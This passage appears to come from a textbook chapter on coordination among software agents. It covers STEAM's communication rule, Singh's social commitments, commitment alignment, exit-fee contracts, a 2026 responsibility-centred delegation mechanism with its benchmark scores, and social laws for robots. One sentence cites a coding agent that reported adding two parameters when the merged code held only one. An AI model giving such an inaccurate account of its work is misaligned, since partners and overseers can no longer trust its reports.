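To avoid flooding the radio, a STEAM agent compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of staying silent. Let τ be the probability that the others don't already know the news, C_mt the cost of the miscoordination that would result, and C_c the cost of the message. If ending the task properly is worth B, then sending the message yields B − C_c, and staying silent yields B − τ × C_mt on average. The agent should send the message if

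τ × C_mt > C_c.

When visibility is good, the pilots don't report reaching each point on their route, because the others can probably see it and little harm follows if they can't. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them, because the harm would be so great if a pilot hadn't.

Uncertain news is harder to handle, because a false alarm can make the team abandon a good plan. If δ is the probability that an event really does end the task, and C_n is the cost of a false alarm, an agent should announce the end of the task only if

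δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n.

Suppose Ben has a sore throat on Wednesday morning, with a one-in-ten chance that it will keep him at home, and Ana's agent doesn't know. A wasted trip would cost £200, an unnecessary cancellation would cost £50, and messages are free. Ben's agent shouldn't call off the trip, because that would save an average of £20 in wasted trips but cost an average of £45 in unnecessary cancellations. STEAM also lets an agent warn the others of a possible threat without ending the task. Ben's agent should do this so that Ana's agent can put off buying the ticket.

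STEAM can also replace a member that fails. The designer specifies whether a task needs all of its roles or only one of them, and which roles depend on others. If the team loses a vital role, each agent looks for a member that could fill it, excluding any whose current role is just as vital. The replacement announces the change and drops any minor duties that conflict with the new role. If no member can replace a lost scout, the helicopters return to base instead of waiting for its report.

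Tambe compared a team that used the selective rule with one that always communicated and one that almost never did. Four helicopters flew a mission under six sets of conditions that varied visibility, communication cost and who could hear which radio channel. The selective team and the team that always communicated completed the mission every time, but the latter sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, its simulation could no longer run in real time on the one computer Tambe gave each team. The team that almost never communicated got stuck on the way to the battle position even in normal conditions.

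The results were less clear in a second task, in which helicopters escorted troop-carrying helicopters. The near-silent team succeeded with one or two messages, far fewer than the selective team sent. But when the transport helicopters arrived late, the near-silent team performed badly, while the selective team still managed. The selective team's extra messages were unnecessary when everything went to plan, but it couldn't know beforehand whether that would happen.

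All 283 of STEAM's rules carried over from the first helicopter task to the second, but only 110 were usable in simulated football. Tambe attributes this partly to the players' failure to recognise when a teammate's pass had gone wrong, and an agent can't report or repair a failure it hasn't noticed. The selective rule also depends on the designer's estimates, since STEAM rates probabilities only as low, medium or high and the designer sets the costs. If the designer underestimates the harm of a misunderstanding, the team's agents will communicate too little.

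*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) contrasts STEAM with an earlier system by Jennings, in which agents announced that a joint goal was achieved as soon as they believed it. It also shows that if communication is free, agents can tell each other everything all the time. Language-model agents can send messages easily, but reading them takes time, and the agents that Mediratta and colleagues tested left many messages unread. For such agents, the communication cost in Tambe's formula should therefore include the reader's time.

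### Whether all coordination reduces to commitments

Jennings also makes a much broader claim, the centrality hypothesis. It holds that every coordination mechanism ultimately reduces to commitments and their reconsideration policies.

Jennings starts with tasks that need all of their parts. Ana's trip is pointless if Ben doesn't come, so it makes sense for her agent to book only if it believes that Ben's agent will do its part. A commitment gives it a reason to believe this. Jennings then reinterprets three coordination methods that don't mention commitments.

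A team can organise its agents into lasting roles. In an electricity network, one agent may diagnose high-voltage faults and another low-voltage ones. An agent that accepts a role makes a broad, long-term commitment, because the others plan on the assumption that it will deal with those faults. The reconsideration policy determines when the group reorganises, for example by dividing the high-voltage work among several agents if one has too much to do.

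Agents can also exchange partial plans that show roughly what each will work on next. In partial global planning, agents told each other only about significant changes to their plans, because reporting every small change could have set off a chain reaction. Jennings counts this rule as an implicit reconsideration policy.

In multi-agent planning, the agents settle all their steps before they start. For example, aircraft can send their intended actions to a coordinator, which works out a plan that avoids collisions. The resulting commitments are detailed but don't last long, because unexpected events are more likely to upset a plan that specifies more steps. The reconsideration policy here is the rule for when to make a new plan.

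These readings are plausible, but it is hard to see what could refute the hypothesis. In Jennings's model, a commitment can be a private resolution, such as deciding to lose 12 pounds, and can come with no rules for reconsidering it. A robot that always uses the left-hand door could therefore count as having a permanent commitment that it never reviews. If any regular behaviour counts as a commitment, the hypothesis gives a designer no guidance.

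Jennings defines coordination as a kind of reasoning and sets aside networks of simple parts with predefined interactions, including neural networks. Purely reactive systems, whose parts respond to what they sense without making plans, therefore fall outside the hypothesis and don't refute it. The restriction is reasonable, but it limits the hypothesis to agents that plan, which leaves out some coordination. In the example from Nwana and colleagues, someone who steps out of a runner's way has coordinated with the runner, though neither has promised anything.

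Jennings mentions Huberman and Hogg's work as a warning of what can go wrong when control is distributed. Clients that all rush to the emptier server take account of one another but fail to coordinate, as one would expect without commitments, so these oscillating systems are not counterexamples either.

The hypothesis is harder to defend in the case where only a tenth of the busier server's clients moved in each round and the load stayed close to even. The clients' choices depended on what the others had done, but none of them had promised to use either server, and none relied on any particular client. A defender could answer that each client is committed to a rule about how often to move, but this saves the hypothesis only by again counting any regular behaviour as a commitment, so that it excludes nothing.

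Partial global planning also fits less well than it first appears. Jennings notes that its agents change their plans so often that they may never reach mutual agreement about their commitments. They may have individual commitments, but joint ones are doubtful.

A narrower, more defensible claim is that an agent needs a commitment from another when it must risk a significant loss before it can see what the other will do. The clients lose almost nothing by switching servers and can then check the load again, so they can manage without commitments. Ana's agent has to buy a non-refundable ticket before it can find out whether Ben will arrive, so it needs a commitment from Ben's agent first.

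## Commitments between independent parties

Ana's and Ben's agents can rely on a joint persistent goal because both have the trip as a goal and each must report when the trip is off. The airline doesn't share that goal, and Ana's agent can't inspect the beliefs or intentions of the airline's server, but the agent still needs to know what the airline owes Ana once she has paid. For dealings like this, researchers define a commitment by what the parties have told each other, not by what they believe or intend.

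### Why mental states are a poor basis between strangers

In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh traces the idea of social commitment to a disagreement with the field's first researchers. Most of them came from artificial intelligence, where a commitment meant an agent's attachment to its own plan, and they extended this to groups by adding mutual beliefs and joint intentions. Singh distinguished this psychological commitment from a social commitment, which one party (the debtor) owes to another (the creditor). Many AI researchers resisted the idea, but Singh credits Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought in insights from social psychology, with supporting it early and arguing that social relationships can't be reduced to mental attitudes.

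Overbooking shows that a party can be committed to doing something without having the goal of doing it. An airline might sell 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats because some passengers usually miss the flight. It can't have the goal of seating all 120, yet it owes every ticket holder a seat and compensates those it leaves behind. If a commitment required that goal, the airline would have no commitment to some of its passengers, and nobody could say which. The airline needn't be deceiving anyone, since it may expect no more than 100 passengers to turn up.

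Mutual belief is also a poor basis for commitments. In another of Singh's examples, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to stop Alessia from buying one elsewhere. Alessia suspects this, so the two don't mutually believe that Bianca will supply the camera. The offer still commits Bianca, and Alessia can complain if Bianca breaks it. Even a doubt at the hundredth level of "she believes that I believe" destroys mutual belief, but it doesn't remove Bianca's commitment. Messages with uncertain timing can't create mutual belief either. According to Singh, builders of systems based on mutual belief therefore assumed that a single message was enough, usually without mentioning the assumption.

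These objections are more serious for strangers than for teams. If Ana's agent doubts that Ben's agent still wants the trip, it has a good reason to reconsider its plans. Levesque and colleagues never claimed that their theory suited rivals. Singh accepts that a commitment is more likely to be effective if the debtor has a matching goal and is competent. Ana's agent can use a social commitment to determine what it can claim from the airline, but not how likely the airline is to deliver.

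Other parties can help hold agents to their commitments. Singh attaches each commitment to an organisational context, such as eBay, which can penalise a seller who doesn't send the goods. Dang, Shrotri and Huhns, in *Distributed Coordination of an Agent Society Based on Obligations and Commitments*, use neutral arbiters that record how well each agent has kept its commitments, so that others can check the record before dealing with it. In their model, the parties can see that an agent cancelled a commitment but not why, so a hotel that cancelled a booking because of a flood would get the same record as one that cancelled to take a guest who would pay more.

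Engineers often ask how to guarantee that agents will keep their commitments. Singh considers this misguided, because leaving commitments unstated doesn't make agents behave any better. That is true, but engineers still have reason to worry. An explicit commitment lets Ana's agent show that the airline broke its word, which helps little unless somebody can then make the airline compensate her or warn its other customers.

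### The form of a social commitment

Researchers write a social commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

The debtor commits to the creditor that if the antecedent becomes true, the consequent will too. For Ana's flight, this might be

C(airline, Ana's agent, £120 paid by 18:00 on Monday, Ana has a seat on Thursday).

The airline has promised a seat in return for £120, but Ana's agent hasn't promised to pay. If Ana needs an unconditional promise from the airline, the antecedent is "true".

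Six operations change who owes what.

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Create** | The debtor | The commitment begins. | The airline offers Ana a seat for £120. |
| **Discharge** | Whoever makes the consequent true | The commitment ends because the creditor has what the debtor promised. | Ana gets her seat. |
| **Cancel** | The debtor | The debtor withdraws. | The airline takes back its offer. |
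| **Release** | The creditor | The creditor lets the debtor off. | Ana's agent turns the offer down. |
| **Delegate** | The debtor | A new debtor takes on the commitment. | The airline has a partner airline carry Ana. |
| **Assign** | The creditor | The debtor now owes the consequent to a new creditor. | Ana's agent transfers the seat to her colleague's agent. |

Delegation needn't free the original debtor. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) defines delegation so that the airline still owes Ana a seat after it delegates, unless it also cancels its own commitment. If delegating alone released the airline, it could escape its commitments by passing them to a partner with no planes.

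Like Jennings, Singh warns against putting more detail into a commitment than the other party needs. In his example, a shop promises a customer a cello string. If it promised the oldest string in stock, it would have to track the age of every string, and the customer couldn't check whether the shop had kept its promise.

Protocols can often leave the order of events open too. Chopra and Singh, in *Commitment Alignment as a Basis for Interoperability in Service Engagements*, describe a customer buying a book under a conventional protocol that requires the shop to deliver before the customer pays. A customer who pays early breaks the protocol, although nobody is worse off. If the protocol specifies only what each party owes, either can go first, and both comply as long as the customer gets the book and the shop gets the money.

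Singh also distinguishes practical commitments to bring something about from dialectical commitments to stand by a claim. The coding agent that reported adding two parameters, when the merged code contained only one, had made a dialectical commitment, so its partner could hold it to the claim even if the agent had believed it.

### One booking from offer to flight

*A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) describes the states a commitment can pass through. Ana's booking passes through three of them if everything goes well.

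| Time | Event | State of the airline's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The airline offers a seat for £120 if Ana's agent pays by 18:00. | Conditional |
| Monday, 10:01 | Ana's agent asks her to approve the flight. | Conditional |
| Monday, 15:00 | Ana approves, and her agent pays. | Detached: the airline now owes the seat unconditionally |
| Thursday | Ana takes her seat. | Satisfied |

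It can also end in other ways:

- If 18:00 passes without payment, the commitment expires.
- If the airline withdraws its offer before Ana's agent pays, the commitment is terminated, and the airline has done nothing wrong.
- If the airline cancels after the payment, or the plane leaves without giving Ana a seat, the commitment is violated.
- If Ben falls ill and Ana's agent releases the airline, the commitment is terminated. Whether Ana gets her money back depends on whether the airline made a separate commitment to refund her.

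The debtor can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later.

The second of these endings is a problem for Ana, because the airline may withdraw at 14:59, just before she approves the flight. The 18:00 deadline limits how long she has to pay, but doesn't oblige the airline to keep the offer open. She would need a second commitment for that:

C(airline, Ana's agent, true, the offer stays open until 18:00).

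This gives her the same protection as a hold on a seat, at the same cost to the airline.

The conditions must also stay true once they become true. For example, a condition could be "Ana's agent has paid", which remains true after the airline spends the money. If the condition were "The airline has £120 from Ana", it could become false again, and the parties could end up arguing about whether the airline still owes her a seat.

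Both sides must also agree on what a message, such as a quote or an advertisement, commits its sender to. A stockbroker's quote usually reports the last known price, whereas a shop's quote is an offer to sell. An agent that confuses the two may think it has a commitment when it has only information. Singh notes that a quote between businesses may stand for 30 days and an airline's quote to a traveller for only a minute.

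### When messages cross

Agents that agree on what every message means can still disagree about what they owe each other, because they may see the messages in different orders. Suppose Ana's agent pays at 15:00, just as the airline sends a message withdrawing its offer. Both apply the rules correctly to what they see. Ana's agent receives the withdrawal after paying, so it ignores the message and expects a seat, while the airline receives the payment after withdrawing the offer and treats it as late.

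Chopra and Singh call two agents aligned if, whenever the creditor concludes that a commitment holds, the debtor does too. The definition deliberately doesn't require the reverse, because no harm follows if the airline thinks it owes Ana a seat that her agent doesn't expect.

Chopra and Singh reject keeping agents aligned by having each wait for an acknowledgement before any change takes effect, because this would let one party block another's decisions. The airline, for example, would need Ana's approval to withdraw its own offer. Their remedy changes what agents conclude from messages and requires them to send certain extra ones, but never makes them wait. Its five principles use the idea of a stronger commitment. One commitment is stronger than another if it promises at least as much on conditions that are no harder to meet. For example, a commitment to provide a seat and a suitcase for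 £120 is stronger than one to provide a seat alone for £120.

| Principle | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| **Novel creation** | They ignore an offer if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has held before. |
| **Complete erasure** | When somebody cancels or releases a commitment, they drop it and all weaker ones. If a strictly stronger one still holds, nothing changes. |
| **Accommodation** | If a rejection or cancellation arrives before the offer it refers to, they act as though the offer had already been made and ended. |
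| **Notification** | A creditor that learns the antecedent has come true tells the debtor, and a debtor that learns the consequent has come true tells the creditor. |
| **Priority** | They settle beforehand whether meeting the antecedent overrides a cancellation or the other way round. |

The first two principles deal with repeated offers. Suppose the airline hears nothing from Ana's agent and sends its offer again while a rejection is already on its way. Without the principles, the airline sees the rejection last and treats the offer as closed, while Ana's agent sees the repeated offer last and treats it as open. With them, the agent ignores the repeat, so both treat the offer as closed. The drawback is that the airline can't renew an offer just by repeating it. It has to improve the offer or put a new reference number on the payment and the seat, which makes it a different deal.

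The parties can settle the case of the crossed payment with a priority rule. If payment takes priority, the airline must respond to the late payment by creating an unconditional commitment to give Ana a seat. If cancellation takes priority, Ana's agent must release the airline from its commitment. Chopra and Singh see no general reason to prefer either rule, so the parties have to choose. If they give cancellation priority, Ana also needs a commitment from the airline to return late payments, because releasing the airline doesn't get her £120 back.

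Chopra and Singh prove that agents following these rules are always aligned once no messages are in transit and every agent has sent the required notifications. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. This is consistent with the results on common knowledge, because aligned agents reach compatible conclusions about a commitment without either needing to know that the other has done so.

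The proof also doesn't account for dishonesty. The rules keep honest agents from disagreeing by accident, but a dishonest agent can exploit a rule that favours it. If payment takes priority, Ana's agent could read the airline's withdrawal, pay anyway and pretend that the messages had crossed. If cancellation takes priority, the airline could similarly cheat by cancelling after it has received the money.

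### Paying to withdraw

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyses contracts that either party can leave by paying the other a fee fixed in advance. A very high fee makes the contract binding in practice, and a fee of zero makes it meaningless.

The parties could instead list every event that would excuse them, but Sandholm and Lesser point out that the parties may not foresee every such event and that the list grows rapidly when combinations of events matter. If only one party can see an event, that party may also lie about whether it happened. With an exit fee, nobody has to prove that an event happened. Each party decides, based on what it has learned, whether leaving is worth the fee.

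The fee for breaking a commitment has to be about right. Suppose a hotel has promised Ana a room, and a tour group then offers more for it. Before any fee, the hotel would gain £50 by breaking its promise, and Ana would lose £60 by having to find another room at short notice. If the fee, paid to Ana, is £40, the hotel breaks its promise because it still gains £10. Ana is £20 worse off, so the two together lose £10. If the fee is £60, breaking the promise would cost the hotel £10, so it keeps the room for Ana.

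A higher fee isn't always better. The table adds a second case, in which the tour group offers enough for the hotel to gain £90.

| Hotel's gain before the fee | Fee | What the hotel does | Hotel's result | Ana's result | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £40 | Leaves | +£10 | −£20 | −£10 |
| £50 | £60 | Stays | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £90 | £60 | Leaves | +£30 | £0 | +£30 |
| £90 | £100 | Stays | £0 | £0 | £0 |

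In the last row, the fee prevents an exit that would have left the hotel better off and Ana no worse off. A fee equal to the other side's loss avoids both mistakes if the hotel simply compares its gain with the fee. But the parties must fix the fee before they know the loss, which is likely to grow as the day of travel approaches, so a fee that rises over time would match it more closely. Sandholm and Lesser recommend rising fees for a different reason, to stop agents from endlessly leaving and remaking the same contracts.

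Exit fees can also make a deal possible when the two sides couldn't agree on a binding contract. An example from Sandholm and Lesser can be applied to Ana's agent and a driver who might take her around the city. If they make no contract, Ana's agent will later find another driver at a price that is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, and the driver will find another job that pays anything from £0 to £110. Ana's agent won't agree to pay more than the £50 it expects to pay later, and the driver won't accept less than the £55 the other job is expected to pay, so no fixed price suits both.

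Now suppose they agree on £52.50, and Ana's agent can leave by paying the driver £30, while the driver can leave by paying Ana's agent £20. The driver has to decide first. Each can take an unusually good outside offer and receives some compensation if the other leaves. On average, Ana's agent pays about £45.80 and the driver earns about £61.70, so both do better than without a contract.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

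The agreement is still less efficient than it could be, because each party would like the other to leave first. A party that leaves pays a fee, but one whose partner leaves is released from the agreement and collects a fee.

Suppose the driver gets an offer of £80 for another job. Leaving would bring in £80 − £20 = £60, which is more than the £52.50 from driving Ana. But Ana's agent will leave if it finds a driver for less than £22.50, which has a probability of 0.225. If that happens, the driver can take the £80 job and also collect £30. Staying is therefore worth

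0.225 × £110 + 0.775 × £52.50 ≈ £65.40

on average, so the driver waits. If drivers considered only their own offers, they would leave for anything above £72.50. Because they hope that the other side will leave, they wait for an offer of about £87.

This can hurt both parties. Suppose Ana's agent finds another driver for £30. Ana's agent stays too, since leaving would cost £30 + £30 = £60, and it pays the original driver £52.50. If the original driver had left, he or she would have made £60, and Ana's agent would have paid £30 and received £20, for a net cost of £10.

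When nobody enforces the order in which the parties announce their decisions, each also wants to go last. If the other has left, the last to decide can collect the fee by claiming that it meant to stay. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each party encrypt its decision before sending it, and reveal the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision. Neither can then read the other's decision before fixing its own.

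A party can also lose by misjudging how likely the other is to leave. In another of their examples, adapted to the same trip, the driver turns down a £55 job to accept £60 from Ana's agent, which can leave the contract by paying £10. The driver believes that no other driver would charge Ana less than £50, and so expects her agent never to leave. If other drivers' prices are in fact spread evenly between £0 and £100, her agent will leave half the time. If the driver can't find other work by then, the contract is worth £35 on average, £20 less than the job the driver turned down.

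Sandholm and Lesser prove that, despite the waiting, the right fees can give both parties a better expected result than any binding contract if better offers are likely enough to come later. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* reports simulations in which the best fees were low but above zero, whether or not the agents looked ahead.

Exit fees also partly answer the question of whose freedom a designer should protect, because the parties can put a price on being able to leave and on being left. This works less well when money can't make up for the loss. For example, a £20 fee would do little for Ana if the driver left her stranded on the way to her wedding.

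### Giving the delegator a duty as well

A social commitment binds only the debtor, so the creditor does not have to check on progress. In a chain of commitments, a failure can therefore go unnoticed. Suppose Ana's agent asks a travel agent to arrange her stay, and the travel agent asks a booking agent to find the room. If the booking agent fails without telling anyone, the travel agent may not notice until Ana arrives.

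*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) requires the delegating agent itself to monitor the work, check the result and step in if something goes wrong, from the moment it makes a request until the commitment ends. The travel agent would have to keep track of the booking agent and find a replacement if it failed, while still owing Ana's agent the complete stay. Each delegating agent therefore manages its own part of the chain, and no central agent has to oversee all of it.

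Their commitments have nine states. A commitment starts as requested, when the other agent owes nothing yet, and becomes agreed once that agent accepts. It is detached when its conditions hold and executing when work has begun. It then ends as discharged, violated, cancelled, released or expired. Before a commitment is discharged, the delegator must check the evidence against criteria that both agents agreed on; a report that the work is finished isn't enough. This check addresses a weakness in the coding pairs that Khatua and colleagues studied, whose members couldn't check each other's claims.

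The delegator also decides whether to record a commitment as discharged or violated. This is reasonable in a team with a single mission, the setting Nguyen and colleagues tested. Between companies, the same rule would let a customer judge its own complaint, so independent parties would probably want a neutral arbiter to keep the record.

They tested the mechanism on two benchmarks with teams of sixteen agents, dividing the tools at random so that no agent could finish a task alone. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks, some of which include deliberate service failures, and Claw-Eval-Live has 105 tasks based on current business workflows. The table compares the mechanism with the best of ten other methods in each case.

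| Benchmark and model | Best other method | Responsibility-centered mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 44.3 | 63.0 |
| Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 | 66.5 | 72.8 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, Qwen3-4B | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 | 71.9 | 79.4 |

The mechanism came first in all four cases, but its lead varied widely. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, it led by 18.7 points on Claw-Eval but only 1.9 on Claw-Eval-Live, and the 1.9-point lead could be due to chance over three runs. Part of the Claw-Eval score rewards recovery from failed services, which is the purpose of the duty to monitor. However, Claw-Eval-Live scores only whether the work was completed, and the mechanism's 7.5-point lead there with GPT-5.4 suggests that the benefit isn't limited to such recoveries.

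### What the duty to monitor contributes

Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the mechanism one at a time and reran Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4. "Responsibility" in the table is their own measure of how well the agents handled failures.

| Version | Task score | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Full mechanism | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| Task goes first to the most relevant agent only | 61.5 | 73.9 |
| Task goes first to one random agent | 59.1 | 67.5 |
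| No explicit duty for the delegator | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No explicit duty for the agent doing the work | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| No commitment states | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| No record of which commitments support others | 60.8 | 68.9 |
| No special message protocol | 46.7 | 69.3 |

Removing the delegator's duty lowered the task score by 12.4 points, to below the 66.5 of the best other method, so the duty seems to matter. Removing the worker's duty or the message protocol lowered the score more. Giving the task to one well-chosen agent at the start, instead of to all sixteen, lowered it by 11.3 points, so some of the advantage comes from how the task is first assigned and not from commitments.

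The responsibility scores are harder to interpret. Each is the average of four percentages: the share of failures an agent reported, the share that led to a relevant change of action, the share of those changes that solved or avoided the problem, and the share of the task the team completed. The full mechanism scored 100.0, 99.0, 67.0 and 65.4 on these, for an average of 82.8. The next best method, AgentVerse, averaged 72.6.

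The last of the four is Claw-Eval's completion score. Nguyen and colleagues report that methods with higher responsibility scores also had higher task scores, but this is partly because completion counts towards both. In their tests of the mechanism's parts, the two scores sometimes rank versions differently. The version without commitment states had the lowest responsibility score, but its task score was almost ten points higher than that of the version without the message protocol.

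The other three percentages aren't fully comparable across methods, because each method is scored only on the failures its own agents encountered. A team that tries fewer services may run into fewer or easier failures. The signals counted as failures also include words such as "overdue" and "expired", which could describe ordinary facts in a task about unpaid bills, even when the service is working properly.

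A separate test shows how hard monitoring is. The mechanism's monitor, running on GPT-5.4, read records of failed teamwork and tried to identify the agent at fault and its error. It scored 66.3 out of 100 for identifying the agent but only 14.7 for identifying both the agent and the error. It still did better than the other models in the comparison, but the comparison didn't include GPT-5.4 without the mechanism, so some of the advantage may come from the model itself. A delegator that monitored this well could often tell which agent to replace, but would seldom know what error to warn the replacement about.

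### Agreeing on both halves of the work

A delegator can also prevent some misunderstandings by stating exactly what each side will do. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which each proposal specifies the sender's steps and the steps it wants its partner to take next. They tested it in Minecraft with pairs of agents that each knew something the other didn't.

In one task, agent A knows that a customer has ordered a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them must make it. If B must make it, A should hand over wooden planks. If A must make it, A should hand over the finished table. Once they have agreed that B will do it, they have two commitments:

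C(A, B, true, B has received the planks)

C(B, A, B has received the planks, the table is in the customer's chest).

B has no obligation until it has the planks. The program checks B's inventory to confirm that they arrived and records the delivery as an event, so A's commitment still counts as fulfilled after B uses up the planks.

Zhu and colleagues compared proposals written in a compact notation, in JSON (a standard data format) with the same information, and in ordinary language. Small models with 0.8 billion parameters completed all 128 groups of tasks with every format. They typically reached a commitment in 2.3 seconds with the compact notation and 7.1 seconds with either JSON or ordinary language. JSON is as structured as the compact notation but more than three times as long, so the time saved came from writing less. With a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the compact notation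 was only about a fifth faster than ordinary language, and both succeeded almost every time.

Longer commitments also helped. On kinds of task the agents hadn't seen in training, pairs that committed to several steps at once succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for pairs that committed to one step at a time. They also made about a third fewer decisions. But nothing in these Minecraft worlds changed unexpectedly, and Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents do best in those conditions. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure what is lost when agents have to revise a long commitment because circumstances change. They also tested only two agents at a time, with messages that always arrived.

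Most of the remaining failures in one set of tests happened because agents kept commitments to do the wrong thing. The agents worked from written descriptions of their tasks, and 2,198 runs failed after the agents had formed a commitment. In 2,181 of these, they did exactly what they had agreed to do, but the agreement itself was wrong. In another test, the researchers deliberately gave DeepSeek the wrong information about who should make the table. It formed 403 commitments in 480 attempts and fulfilled them all, but never completed the original task. Checking whether an agent kept its commitment would not have caught these failures, so somebody also has to check the result against what the customer ordered.

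## Conventions and social laws

A commitment covers a single interaction between particular parties, who have to exchange messages to create it. Agents that face the same problem repeatedly can avoid most of those messages by all following the same rule. If Ana's and Ben's agents had both followed the rule that whoever suggests a trip chooses the day, they would not have each switched to the other's preferred day.

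The philosopher David Lewis analysed rules of this kind in *Convention* (1969). In Lewis's sense, a convention is one of several stable solutions to a coordination problem. Each party follows it because it expects the others to, and a different rule would have worked if everyone had expected that one instead. (Jennings uses the same word for reconsideration policies, which are something else.)

A convention can get the two robots through their two doors without exchanging messages. Suppose the robots face each other, with one door to the east and the other to the west. The robot facing north has the east door on its right, and the robot facing south has the west door on its right. If both keep right, they leave by different doors. Keeping left would work equally well, and they jam only if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Instead of making different choices, the robots now only have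 to adopt the same rule, which suits identical copies of a program. But the rule relies on the robots facing different ways. If both faced north, both would head for the east door.

### Traffic laws for robots

A designer can build such rules into a system before it runs. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, call these rules social laws and assume that every agent obeys them. They present social laws as a middle way between two extremes. At one extreme, a single programmer plans every robot's moves, but has to start again whenever somebody adds a robot. At the other, robots negotiate or ask a central controller for help whenever they are about to collide, which in a busy building might be at every step. A social law prevents most of these conflicts and leaves the remaining decisions to each robot's own programmer.

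Their main example is a grid with n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring square. Two robots collide if they are in the same square. The robots receive new destinations at unpredictable times.

If the robots can't sense each other, the designer can make them all move constantly along one winding route that visits every square and returns to its start. They never collide, and each reaches any destination within n² steps. However, the robots can't make any decisions about how they move under this law, and a robot may have to travel the whole grid to reach the square just behind it.

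Robots that can see one square ahead can use a system of one-way streets. Traffic runs right along odd-numbered streets and left along even-numbered ones, and cross streets alternate between down and up. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. To reach a square inside a block, a robot enters at a fixed point, waits for a set time, then crosses the block in a fixed number of steps by a route that passes its destination. Since every robot takes equally long to cross, a later one can't catch up with an earlier one.

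The table applies Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorems to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares and a trip that would take a lone robot 1,000 steps. It leaves out terms that become negligible on very large grids.

| Social law | What the robots must sense | Time for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| **Winding route** | Nothing | Up to 1,000,000 steps |
| **One-way streets** | Robots one square away | About 3,000 steps |
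| **One-way streets without the set wait**, if restarting takes 1.5 steps | Robots one square away | About 1,500 steps |
| **One large loop**, with some choice of path on the way round | Nothing | Up to 4,000 steps |

The one-way streets work this well only when there are far fewer robots than rows. The large loop can take many more robots, but a robot with several destinations may have to go round several times. A robot can switch off its motor during the set wait, so over long distances it uses hardly any more energy than it would alone. The best law depends on whether the owner cares more about time or energy, and on how easily the robots can stop and start.

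### Finding a useful law

A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot could reach its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore have the designer list the states that matter, such as being at each possible destination. A law is useful if an agent can get from any of these states to any other with a plan that obeys the law and works whatever the other agents lawfully do. This definition makes the balance between freedom and chaos more precise, since the law must restrict the other agents enough to make a plan reliable while leaving the agent enough actions to have one.

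Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A designer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case as the number of states grows. They show that anyone with such a method could also quickly solve a well-known logic problem, assigning true or false to each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds.

The proof turns each condition into a stage that an agent must pass. If the condition is "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", the agent can pass by performing the action "x", but only if the law forbids the opposite action, "not x". It can also pass by performing "y" if the law forbids "not y", or "not z" if the law forbids "z". A law that gets the agent through every stage must therefore forbid the right action in each pair, which amounts to choosing which variables are true.

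This difficulty is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the designer needs to find the law only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes manageable when an agent's state divides into a few separate parts, such as a robot's position, direction and arm, and only a few laws affect each part. Designers can instead write laws by hand, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did for the grid.

Several laws may be useful in the same system. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing one that restricts the agents as little as possible, so that they have the most room to change their behaviour when their goals or abilities change.

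The assumption that everyone obeys is harder to defend when the agents have different designers. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that some laws might then be irrational to follow. A robot has its own reason to keep right when all the others do, because it would otherwise soon collide with one of them. But a client has a reason to disobey a law that sends it to the slower of two servers. Independent owners can therefore rely on a law that is also a convention in Lewis's sense, but any other law needs a penalty.

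### Conventions without a designer

Designers can't write a law about a choice that doesn't exist yet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, imagine factory robots that start work on a new product after five years. The robots can join its parts with either of two fasteners, both invented after the robots were built. Both fasteners work, but parts from robots that use different ones won't fit together without an expensive conversion. The designer couldn't have told the robots which fastener to use, but could have given them a general rule for learning from experience.

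Shoham and Tennenholtz study a rule called highest cumulative reward. Each robot keeps a running total of what each action has earned it, and switches when the other action's total is higher. Suppose four robots, A, B, C and D, meet in pairs in a corridor. Both robots in a pair gain 1 point if they keep to the same side and lose 1 point if they don't. A and B start by keeping right, and C and D start by keeping left.

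| Meeting | What the robots do | Points each | What changes | Robots now keeping right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A keeps right, C keeps left | −1 | Both switch, because their current action has −1 and the other has 0. | B, C |
| 2 | B and C keep right | +1 | Nothing | B, C |
| 3 | A keeps left, B keeps right | −1 | Nothing, because each robot's two totals are equal. | B, C |
| 4 | A keeps left, C keeps right | −1 | A switches, because left has −2 and right has −1. | A, B, C |
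| 5 | C keeps right, D keeps left | −1 | D switches, because left has −1 and right has 0. C's totals are equal, so it stays. | A, B, C, D |

From now on, every meeting adds a point to keeping right, so no robot has a reason to switch. If the robots had met in a different order, they could all have ended up keeping left. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that in this game the rule is equivalent to copying what most of the robots one has met were doing.

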